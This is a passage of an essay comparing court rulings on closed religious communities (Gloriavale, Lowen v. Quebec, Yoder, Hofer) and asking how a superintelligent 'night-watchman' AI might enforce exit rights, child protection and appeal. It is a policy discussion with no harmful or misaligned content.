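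The rulings' implications for people who are content to stay are less clear. A court can declare someone an employee only if that person applies or agrees in writing, so a member who considers herself a volunteer need not seek a declaration. But if two women work on the same roster, it is hard to see how only the one who later leaves could have been an employee. Inglis thought people who had joined as adults were more likely to have a truly voluntary relationship, but she said that freely choosing to work would not settle whether someone was an employee.

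Labour inspectors had concluded in 2017 and again in 2021 that people working at Gloriavale were not employees. In the second inquiry, they relied partly on residents' statements that they were happy and had signed the documents willingly. Inglis found that the leaders had taught residents what to tell officials. One former member described how loyal men would stand near visiting inspectors so that the inspectors would interview them. Like Frieda Yoder, these residents had good reason to give the expected answer, whatever they actually thought.

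### Wages where nobody owns anything

The leaders also argued that treating members as employees was incompatible with their religion. Inglis replied that the community already paid the partners in its businesses, who passed the money to the common account. *What We Believe* tells members to hand over any money they earn to the leaders. The religious objection was to keeping wages, and a believer could still receive them and give them away.

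If members who stay were paid wages, most of the money would return to the community, apart from taxes and similar charges. A member who leaves, however, can claim her unpaid wages. Employment law may therefore give her some money to start again without changing who owns the land. The Interlake converts could not get such money by claiming a share of their colony's assets.

The cost could still be serious. Temple testified that the partnership could afford to pay the minimum wage to only about 60 of its 130 partners. Inglis answered that many organisations would prefer not to pay their workers, and that the community's land purchases did not suggest poverty. Its main trust had net assets of about $47 million, according to News Wire's *Gloriavale trust loses charity status for serious wrongdoing* (2026). But if hundreds of people claimed years of back pay, the community might have to sell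 land that supports those who remain.

In later rulings, Inglis identified the Overseeing Shepherd as the employer of the women (RNZ, *Court finds Gloriavale's Overseeing Shepherd was employer of former members*, 2023) and then of the men (RNZ, *Gloriavale's leader was employer of children working there, court rules*, 2024).

The leaders sought to appeal against the women's ruling. New Zealand's Court of Appeal rejected their four proposed questions but suggested two narrower ones, asking whether the women had worked for hire or reward and, if not, whether they were volunteers. The court thought these might have "wider significance for religious or volunteer organisations", Thomson Reuters reports. The former members tried to stop the appeal, but the country's Supreme Court (2024) refused to intervene. The Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2025. Temple's lawyer said members had worked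 to support a communal ethos, according to RNZ's *Gloriavale worker decision appealed by community leader* (2025). The two questions concern the weakest part of Inglis's reasoning, since a broad idea of reward could make many people in religious orders employees.

In June 2026 the members' claims for unpaid wages survived a legal challenge, although the Labour Inspector lost because of a time limit, according to Human Resources Director's *Gloriavale wage arrears claims survive as Labour Inspector loses on timing* (2026). In September the charities regulator removed the trust from its register for at least three years, relying heavily on the employment rulings.

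### The closure of Gloriavale's school

In a separate case, on 25 November 2026, the High Court upheld the government's decision to cancel the registration of Gloriavale's school, according to 1News' *Gloriavale school to close as High Court dismisses challenge* (2026). The school has about 80 pupils and is due to close by 18 December.

The reason was safety rather than the curriculum, because government reviewers found in 2023 and 2025 that the school was not physically and emotionally safe. They were concerned about how it protected children and how its leaders responded to allegations of staff misconduct. Hopeful Christian had gone to prison in the 1990s for sex offences against young women in the community, and then returned to lead it until his death in 2018.

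By 2026 the school had improved and met seven of the eight conditions for registration, including those on curriculum and teaching, according to News Wire's *Gloriavale school registration cancelled after ERO finds children still are not safe* (2026). Reviewers saw settled classrooms and structured lessons in reading and mathematics. The school still failed the condition on safety, and the Secretary for Education confirmed the cancellation of its registration.

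The school board called the closure "an overuse of state power on a religious and cultural minority", according to News Wire's *Gloriavale Christian School on New Zealand's West Coast to close* (2026). It also argued that officials had made errors of law and relied on irrelevant information. Justice Karen Grau, who was deciding only whether the closure was lawful, held that officials could consider safety problems in the wider community because the school was embedded in it.

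Her reasoning is sensible for a school whose staff and pupils live under the same leaders, since a child who reports abuse in class goes home to the same community. But the school could not meet the condition just by improving its lessons, and closing it leaves the children living in that community. 1News notes that a review found parents who taught their children at home in the commune were failing to meet national standards, so some pupils could get worse teaching if their families choose home teaching. The education ministry says it has other schools ready.

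### Lowen v. Quebec

Lowen and Wasserstein had belonged to the Tosh community in Boisbriand, north of Montreal, whose members speak mainly Yiddish. They complained that boys there spent nearly the whole school day on religious texts and learned very little of the ordinary Quebec curriculum. Lowen said he had left school with poor English, almost no French and only basic arithmetic.

They asked the court to declare that Quebec had failed in its duty to make sure children in the community received the education the law required. They did not seek damages. They hoped the declaration would push officials to act for the children still there.

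The Quebec Superior Court refused to issue a declaration in 2020. Quebec had changed its education law in 2017, tightening the supervision of home-schooling and making it easier for officials to find children missing from the school system. Hasidic boys could study religion at a religious school and cover the ordinary subjects at home under official supervision. The judge therefore thought a declaration about the earlier arrangements would serve little purpose.

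The 2017 change in the law mattered so much because the couple had sought a declaration, which was useful only if the problem continued. If Lowen had sought damages for his own schooling, the new law could not have made up for the years he had lost. But he would have had to prove the amount of his loss, which a declaration did not require, and he would probably have faced an argument that he had sued too late.

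The Gloriavale claimants were in a better position. The community told the court in 2022 that it had abolished the transition year, but the boys who had worked through it could still claim to have been employees.

A court can also be too quick to treat a new law as a solution. Quebec had required children to attend school long before 2017, and the couple complained that officials had not enforced the rules. A court could not tell from the wording of the law whether the new system worked, because that depended on what boys were learning at home.

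### Practical training and life outside

In 1972 Chief Justice Burger expected that farm skills and habits of hard work would help Amish people who left the community find jobs. Some of the Gloriavale evidence supports his view. The men had years of experience on dairy farms and in factories, and Daniel had driven diggers and trucks. They may well have been employable, but Inglis did not examine how they fared in the job market.

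But their training served the community's needs rather than their own plans. Levi enjoyed building work and wanted an apprenticeship, but a leader refused and sent him back to the honey business. Temple, Gloriavale's leader, accepted that its education did not equip children for the outside world, and that keeping them apart from that world was part of a strategy to keep them in the community. This is stronger evidence than Wisconsin had, because it came from the community's leader rather than a critic or an unhappy former member.

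The transition year also shows the risk of courts judging such training by its official description. Officially, it was an approved vocational programme for 15-year-olds, much like the arrangements that Burger thought states could supervise. Its real nature became clear only when former pupils described their working days and a teacher was cross-examined. In *Yoder*, nobody had tracked what an Amish teenager actually did during the two years in dispute.

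Lowen had no farm training to replace the missing lessons, so his case raises a different doubt, which bears more on Justice White's hope that people who leave can catch up later. An Amish eighth-grader can read English and do arithmetic, so she can start a high school course as an adult, but a man who wants to study or work in Quebec and has almost no French must learn the language first.

These cases are limited evidence about the Amish because the communities differ. Amish parents generally decide what work their children do, often on a family farm or in a family business, and no single leader assigns jobs to several hundred people. The *Yoder* record contains nothing like the beatings at Gloriavale. Wisconsin was arguing about one or two years of school after a basic education, while Lowen complained about nearly all of his schooling. The claimants were also few, and unhappy enough to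 sue, so their experience may not be typical even of those who left.

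## The rules these cases yield and how an AI might enforce them

Lowen and the Gloriavale claimants asked judges to rule on upbringings that were already over. A government that wanted to act sooner would need rules for communities that nobody has sued yet. The ten main rulings come from five countries and several branches of law, so they don't form a single code, but another authority could adopt the rule behind each one. Under some recent proposals, an AI would have the related job of letting many communities live as they like while enforcing a few common limits.

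### Ten rulings compared

For *Mozert* and *Mahmoud*, the last column gives the cost of leaving the public schools, because the parents in those cases were not leaving a religion.

| Case | Who brought it | Whose interest counted most | Who had to prove what | Result | What leaving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yoder* (1972) | Wisconsin, against three fathers | Parents | Fathers: serious harm to their religion. State: harm from an exemption | School could end after eighth grade | Short schooling; shunning if baptised |
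| *Mozert* (1987) | Seven families, against a school board | School board | Families: that pupils had to affirm or do something against their faith | No opt-out | School fees or teaching at home |
| *Mahmoud* (2025) | Parents, against a school board | Parents | Parents: a threat to their child's religious upbringing. Board: a need to refuse opt-outs | Notice and opt-outs during the case | Often $10,000 or more a year |
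| *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) | Expelled members, against their colony | Colony | Expelled members: a right to a share | No share | Home, work and all property |
| *Lakeside* (1992) | Colony, against seven people who would not go | People facing removal | Colony: a valid expulsion | The seven could stay | Home and living |
| Norway (2026) | Jehovah's Witnesses, against the state | Community | State: undue pressure on members or serious harm to children | Refusals of grants and registration struck down | Most contact with believing friends and relatives |
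| *Re G* (2012) | One parent, against the other | Children | Neither parent; the judge compared two schools | Less strict school | A court fight over the children |
| *Weisberger* (2017) | Father, against mother | Children | Each parent: that the change they wanted would be good for the children | Home with mother, Hasidic schools | Control of schooling, and nearly custody |
| Gloriavale (2022, 2023) | Nine former members | Workers | Former members: that they had really been employees | Declared employees | Money, and often family contact |
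| *Lowen* (2020) | Two former members, against Quebec | Government, which had changed the law | Former members: that a declaration would still be useful | No declaration | A new start with almost no French |

Several of these results depended on which side had to produce evidence about people who had left or wanted to leave. The Gloriavale claimants had an easier task than Wisconsin or Norway because they could describe their own working days. If the Amish had needed to prove that people who left did well, or the Witnesses had needed to prove that nobody stayed out of fear, either might have lost on the same evidence.

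### What each rule requires a judge to find out

Under *Yoder*, a community may end its children's schooling early if more school would seriously harm its religion and the community's own training meets the state's aims, unless the state proves that the exemption would do harm. To apply this rule, a judge has to find out what teenagers learn instead and how people who leave the community fare.

*Mahmoud* lets parents withdraw a child from particular lessons that threaten the faith they are passing on, unless the school can show that it must refuse. A judge must estimate how much pressure a lesson puts on a child of a given age. *Mozert* would let the school refuse as long as pupils only had to read and discuss the material, so a judge would need to know only what teachers required pupils to say or do. The two decisions can lead to opposite results for the same storybook, and a new system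 would have to choose between them.

Wrongly granting an opt-out is also less risky than wrongly granting an exemption. A pupil excused from a storybook still spends the day with teachers and classmates from outside her community, who may notice if something is wrong at home, while a teenager who leaves school at 14 may have no such contact. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before granting an exemption, whatever the religion.

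The rulings on adult members protect either a fair procedure or a payment. *Lakeside* forbids a community to put people out of their homes without notice and a chance to answer, so a judge must decide what those people knew before the meeting. Under *Wall*, someone who has lost only a place in the congregation cannot get a court hearing, so a judge must determine whether membership carried a home, a job or a binding contract. Under *Hofer v. Hofer*, a community can keep everything if its members agreed to own nothing and were legally free to leave. The judge has to read the agreement but need not consider how hard it would be to leave.

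Under the Gloriavale rulings, people count as employees if they work on the leaders' orders and depend on that work for their keep, whatever they have signed. Applying this test requires looking closely at daily life, including who drew up the roster and what happened to people who refused.

In most of the school cases, the parents' claim decided the outcome, and the child's separate interest became central only when the parents disagreed. *Re G* favours the school that leaves a child better able to choose a life later, so the judge needs evidence about what former pupils go on to do. *Weisberger* gives great weight to the child's existing upbringing, so the judge has to assess the child's present ties, but it forbids a court to make a parent practise a religion.

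The Norwegian majority would let the state withdraw privileges over shunning only if the state proved that the practice put undue pressure on members or seriously harmed children. Much of that evidence is known only to people who have stayed. *Lowen* suggests that a court may decline to rule on past neglect once a new law covers the problem. Someone then has to check whether children are learning more than before the law changed.

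### One community under all the rules

Suppose 60 adults at a settlement called Larkfield share a fruit farm and a cannery and own nothing individually. Their school ends at age 14, and teenagers work in the cannery until they are baptised at 18. Members avoid anyone who leaves. Miriam, who is 38 and grew up there, has lost her faith, but her husband, Caleb, still believes. Their daughter, Anna, is 15, and their son, Joel, is eight.

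Anna packs fruit for 40 hours a week. Larkfield would call this vocational training to keep its exemption under *Yoder*. Under the Gloriavale rulings, she would be an employee if the leaders set her hours and she would lose her room and board by refusing to work. The same facts support both descriptions. The more productive Anna is, the stronger the evidence that she can support herself, and also that a business is relying on her labour instead of sending her to school.

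If Miriam leaves, *Hofer v. Hofer* gives her no share of the farm, but as an unpaid employee she could claim wages. At $15 an hour for 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, she would be owed $30,000 a year before any deduction for her keep. If the law let her claim for six years, that would be $180,000, and ten such claims would cost Larkfield $1.8 million. A rule meant to protect workers would then reduce the common property that the *Hofer* rule is meant to protect.

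Larkfield could avoid later claims by paying everyone on Friday and collecting the wages as gifts on Saturday. Chief Judge Inglis pointed out that believers may give their pay away. But after six years of this, a member who left would have no unpaid wages to claim, and the community would still have the money. She would be almost as poor as the Interlake converts. To help her, a judge would have to decide whether money she had to give in order to stay was really a gift.

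While Joel's parents agree on his schooling, officials would have to justify overruling them. Once Miriam leaves, either parent can ask a judge to choose. A judge following *Re G* would probably send him to a school in town, while one following *Weisberger* would probably keep him where he is. Anna is old enough for a judge to consider her wishes, though she would have the same reasons as Frieda Yoder to give the expected answer.

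Larkfield's elders then tell Miriam's relatives to avoid her. The Norwegian majority would not intervene without proof that such treatment keeps people from leaving. If the elders also tell families to keep their children away from Joel whenever he has seen his mother, the English appeal judges in the Manchester case would see this as pressure a court should resist, if necessary by threatening to move Joel. The elders could therefore lawfully isolate Miriam but not use her son's friends to keep her from seeing him. When deciding whether to leave, she would probably find it hard to separate these two kinds of pressure.

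No judge has had to reconcile all these rules, because each ruling binds only the courts of its own country or state. A single authority over many communities would have to choose among the rules.

### Nozick's framework and the problem of children

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a minimal state within which people could found communities of any kind, including very strict ones. The state would keep communities from attacking one another and protect each person's right to leave. Communities could impose rules on their members that the state could not impose on its citizens. A commune, for example, could require everyone who lived there to share equally.

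This is close to Chief Justice Cartwright's view in *Hofer v. Hofer*, but Nozick left open what a person who leaves may take. He was also unsure what to do about someone whose community had paid for her education because she had agreed to use it there. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book about communities organised through blockchains (shared digital ledgers), considers whether such a community may keep a departing member's assets, and whether people can really leave if doing so would ruin them.

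Nozick recognised that leaving a community is much harder for someone with roots there than staying out is for a newcomer. He suggested that people joining could write compensation into their agreement in case the community later changed its character, and use the money to leave. Miriam never had that opportunity because she was born at Larkfield, and its rules were in place before she could bargain over them.

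Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a community suits its members. In Nozick's model, a community is ideal for its members if none of them would rather belong to another community that could last. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that people's decision to stay is evidence of this only if nobody coerces them and moving costs them nothing. If Miriam would pay $20,000 to live elsewhere but leaving would cost her $30,000, she will stay, and anyone who only counted departures would assume she was content. For the same reason, high retention among the Amish is weak evidence that they are content.

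On children, Nozick said only that someone must make sure they know about the alternatives in the world. He admitted that a community might not want its young people to hear about a sexually freer community a hundred miles away, and he did not resolve the conflict.

*Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, an essay on a libertarian blog, opposes a compulsory curriculum because one standard may not suit every community and officials could use it to promote their own views. It argues that neglect would be rare, since a community has to trade to survive and so will teach its children useful skills. It proposes that children who still missed a basic education could sue their parents or the community's leaders for damages once they grew up.

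Gloriavale casts doubt on the argument about trade. Its businesses supported the community even though its schooling did not prepare children for life outside. A community can prosper with a few skilled managers and many people doing simple work, such as picking sticks out of moss.

Lawsuits by grown children would let a court look at what happened to one person, which is an advantage over a general curriculum. But parents at Larkfield could not pay an award, so the suit would have to be against the community. The award would also come too late for the plaintiff to learn French at the age when it is easiest. The essay considers letting a relative sue while the child is young, which would reduce the delay, but only if a relative was willing to oppose the community.

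### Alexander's Archipelago

Children have much more protection in Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Alexander imagines groups of like-minded people settling a chain of empty islands, each group under its own charter. A central government called UniGov prevents wars between the communities and deals with harms, such as pollution, that spread from one to another. It also stops outsiders from sending a community unwanted films or ideas.

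UniGov's most important task is to protect children. It enforces strict laws on how communities raise them. Whatever else children study, they must take a class from a UniGov representative about the other islands and how to reach them. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket out at the nearest UniGov embassy, and those with no particular destination can move to the capital.

This is a more practical right to leave than any court in these cases provided, because the government pays for the journey and offers somewhere to live. It would have helped the converts at Interlake a lot but Lowen less, since a boy who learns in one class that Montreal exists can still lack the French he needs to work there.

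The compulsory class would also revive the dispute in *Mozert*, because a UniGov teacher would present other ways of life as equal to the community's own, with the stated aim of helping children leave. American parents could cite *Mahmoud* against it. UniGov would have a strong reply, that without the class some children might never learn they could leave, but it would have to admit that the class is not neutral between staying and leaving.

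Alexander sets no minimum age for using the ticket. A 16-year-old who asks to go is a fairly easy case, but an eight-year-old may ask after a quarrel about bedtime. UniGov would also punish even slight coercion to keep someone from leaving, which raises the question about shunning that divided the Norwegian judges. An embassy official would have to settle both questions before knowing whom to help.

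UniGov would itself add an exit cost. To deter families from using one island's expensive schools and then moving somewhere with lower taxes, it would charge people who did this a higher tax rate after they left. Alexander saw the problem with making a woman pay the community that had oppressed her and suggested that she pay UniGov instead, but she would still have less money to start again with.

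He doubted that exit rights would change much in practice. Americans can move between states easily, but few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs, friends and families where they are. He offered the Archipelago as a pure case for comparison and did not think it was a practical solution.

### Giving the job to an AI

Nozick's minimal state is often called a night-watchman state, and two recent proposals would make the watchman a superintelligent AI. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) is about colonies around other stars, where help from a distant capital could take millions of years to arrive. Each colony's founding spacecraft would carry an AI more powerful than anything the colonists could build. The AI would protect property and prevent people from destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the colonists would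 govern themselves. Forethought credits the idea to a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* limits the idea to Earth. Its AI would stop invasions, large biological attacks and the building of rival AIs that might overpower it, but would leave ordinary crime to national governments.

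Neither proposal includes a rule about children or gives members a specific right to leave their community. An AI that enforced only these limits would not object to anything at Larkfield. Forethought would also let people in different star systems ask the AI to enforce contracts between them. If a similar AI enforced contracts within a community, it would hold Miriam to Larkfield's articles, as Cartwright would have, with nobody in Pigeon's position to object.

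Other writers give more weight to leaving. Ramsahoye (2026) revisits Nozick and UniGov for a world with advanced AI in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, and warns that the barriers a community builds to protect its culture can also trap its members. AI could make these barriers much stronger by screening every message from outside, and eventually by shaping members so that they never want to use their freedom to leave. Ramsahoye would allow non-violent intervention from outside where a regime suppresses its members' right to leave. The article has no separate rule for children, though their upbringing is the obvious place for a community to start shaping people.

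*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* surveys several such ideas and finds that they don't adequately explain who would enforce exit rights against very powerful opponents. It gives religious education and family practices as examples where protecting a person is hard to distinguish from imposing values on her community. It predicts that the distinction will become harder to draw if the enforcer is far more capable than the community.

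None of these works discusses *Yoder*, *Hofer v. Hofer* or the other rulings, so any lesson for an AI controller is an inference from the cases. The courts that decided them also had much less power than these proposals would give a machine.

### Appeal, dissent and somewhere else to go

In six of the ten cases in the table, a higher court overturned a lower one. These were disputed cases, so the proportion would be lower for ordinary ones, but the mistakes could be serious. Without an appeal, Chava Weisberger would have had to practise Hasidic Judaism to keep seeing her children without supervision. An AI controller with no one above it would need some other way to discover such a mistake.

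Dissenting judges also publish their reasons, and later judges sometimes adopt them. The majority in *Mahmoud*, for example, took up the phrase from *Yoder* that the dissenters in *Lyng* had relied on. Whether or not that was an improvement, lawyers could trace the argument and challenge it again. An AI could write out the best case against its own decision, but that would not be the same as a dissent by an independent judge who had heard the evidence.

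The proposals do include ways to correct the AI. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests a panel of people or AIs to settle unclear rules. It also suggests having one system choose an action, a second check that it is within the rules and a third carry it out. Changing the AI's basic duties would require a consensus of the major powers. That is a sensible protection against a coup, but someone who thought the rules themselves were unfair would have to persuade those powers, whereas Daniel Hofer needed to persuade only a majority of seven judges.

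Forethought also worries about the opposite risk, that someone will change the rules for bad reasons if they are easy to change. It would let legitimate authorities update them, for example after a universal vote, though that might be little use to a small sect or to people who had left one. Forethought also notes that one flaw could affect every colony if all the AIs were identical. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. An AI appeal court would face the same trade-off, since a copy of the first system might repeat its mistake and a very different system might introduce a new one.

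The Amish could also move to another state, as many of the New Glarus families did. Moving was expensive, but it put them under different officials and laws. Under a single controller, a family could change communities but would still live under the same judge. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this a layer of enforcement that nobody can exit. It says the problem is probably not fatal, since liberal states already work this way. But people can sometimes leave a liberal state, and other countries can show that a different rule works better.

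### Where an AI might do better

Humans have not handled these cases well enough to justify dismissing AI enforcement. Labour inspectors twice failed to see through what Gloriavale's residents told them, and the limited evidence Wisconsin presented at trial may have affected how courts treated Amish children for the next half-century.

An AI could have spoken privately and repeatedly with every worker at Gloriavale, not just those who stood near the inspectors. It could compare what members said with their hours and bank accounts, and notice that far fewer girls than boys were leaving. It could also follow people after they left to collect the evidence that was missing in *Yoder*. The AI would not have to make the final decision, since a court or a school inspector could use the same information.

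An AI might also treat religions more equally. Burger admired the Amish, and Pentecostal parents who later relied on his opinion failed. An AI could apply one standard to both groups without favoring the Amish for their way of life or holding an unpopular preacher against the Pentecostals. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that an impartial AI judge could work with vaguer rules than people would trust one another to apply. The same commenter doubts that it would necessarily be better than an impartial human judge, and notes that powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges when they had the chance.

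Applying a standard consistently would not show that it is the right one. Cartwright and Pigeon could each have applied their own view consistently to every colony in Canada. If Cartwright was wrong, an AI that followed him everywhere would repeat his mistake for every person who left, and no community would have a different rule to compare against.

Better detection would also require a much more intrusive AI than the night watchmen in these proposals. Forethought expects its AI to monitor large industrial sites and the use of computing power, and says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code. Much of the pressure in these cases came in private conversations, such as a mother's warning about hell or a meeting with three elders. To detect it, an AI would have to listen in homes and places of worship. It might also need to collect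 taxes to pay for this monitoring. Kukathas objected to Nozick's state partly because taxes could destroy communities that produce little surplus, according to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*.

Even a very accurate AI would make many false accusations if coercion were uncommon. Suppose 200 of 10,000 members are staying only because someone is coercing them. The AI flags 90 per cent of them, but also 5 per cent of the other 9,800. It would flag 180 members who are being coerced and 490 who are not, so only about 27 per cent of its warnings would be right.

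The harm from those mistakes depends on what the AI does next. If it only offers each adult a private conversation, some money and a ticket out, the 490 can decline. If it fines their communities or orders their relatives to behave differently, most of the people it disrupts will be living as they wish. A young child cannot make proper use of a private offer, so someone would have to decide whether to overrule the parents based on a type of warning that was wrong nearly three times in four.
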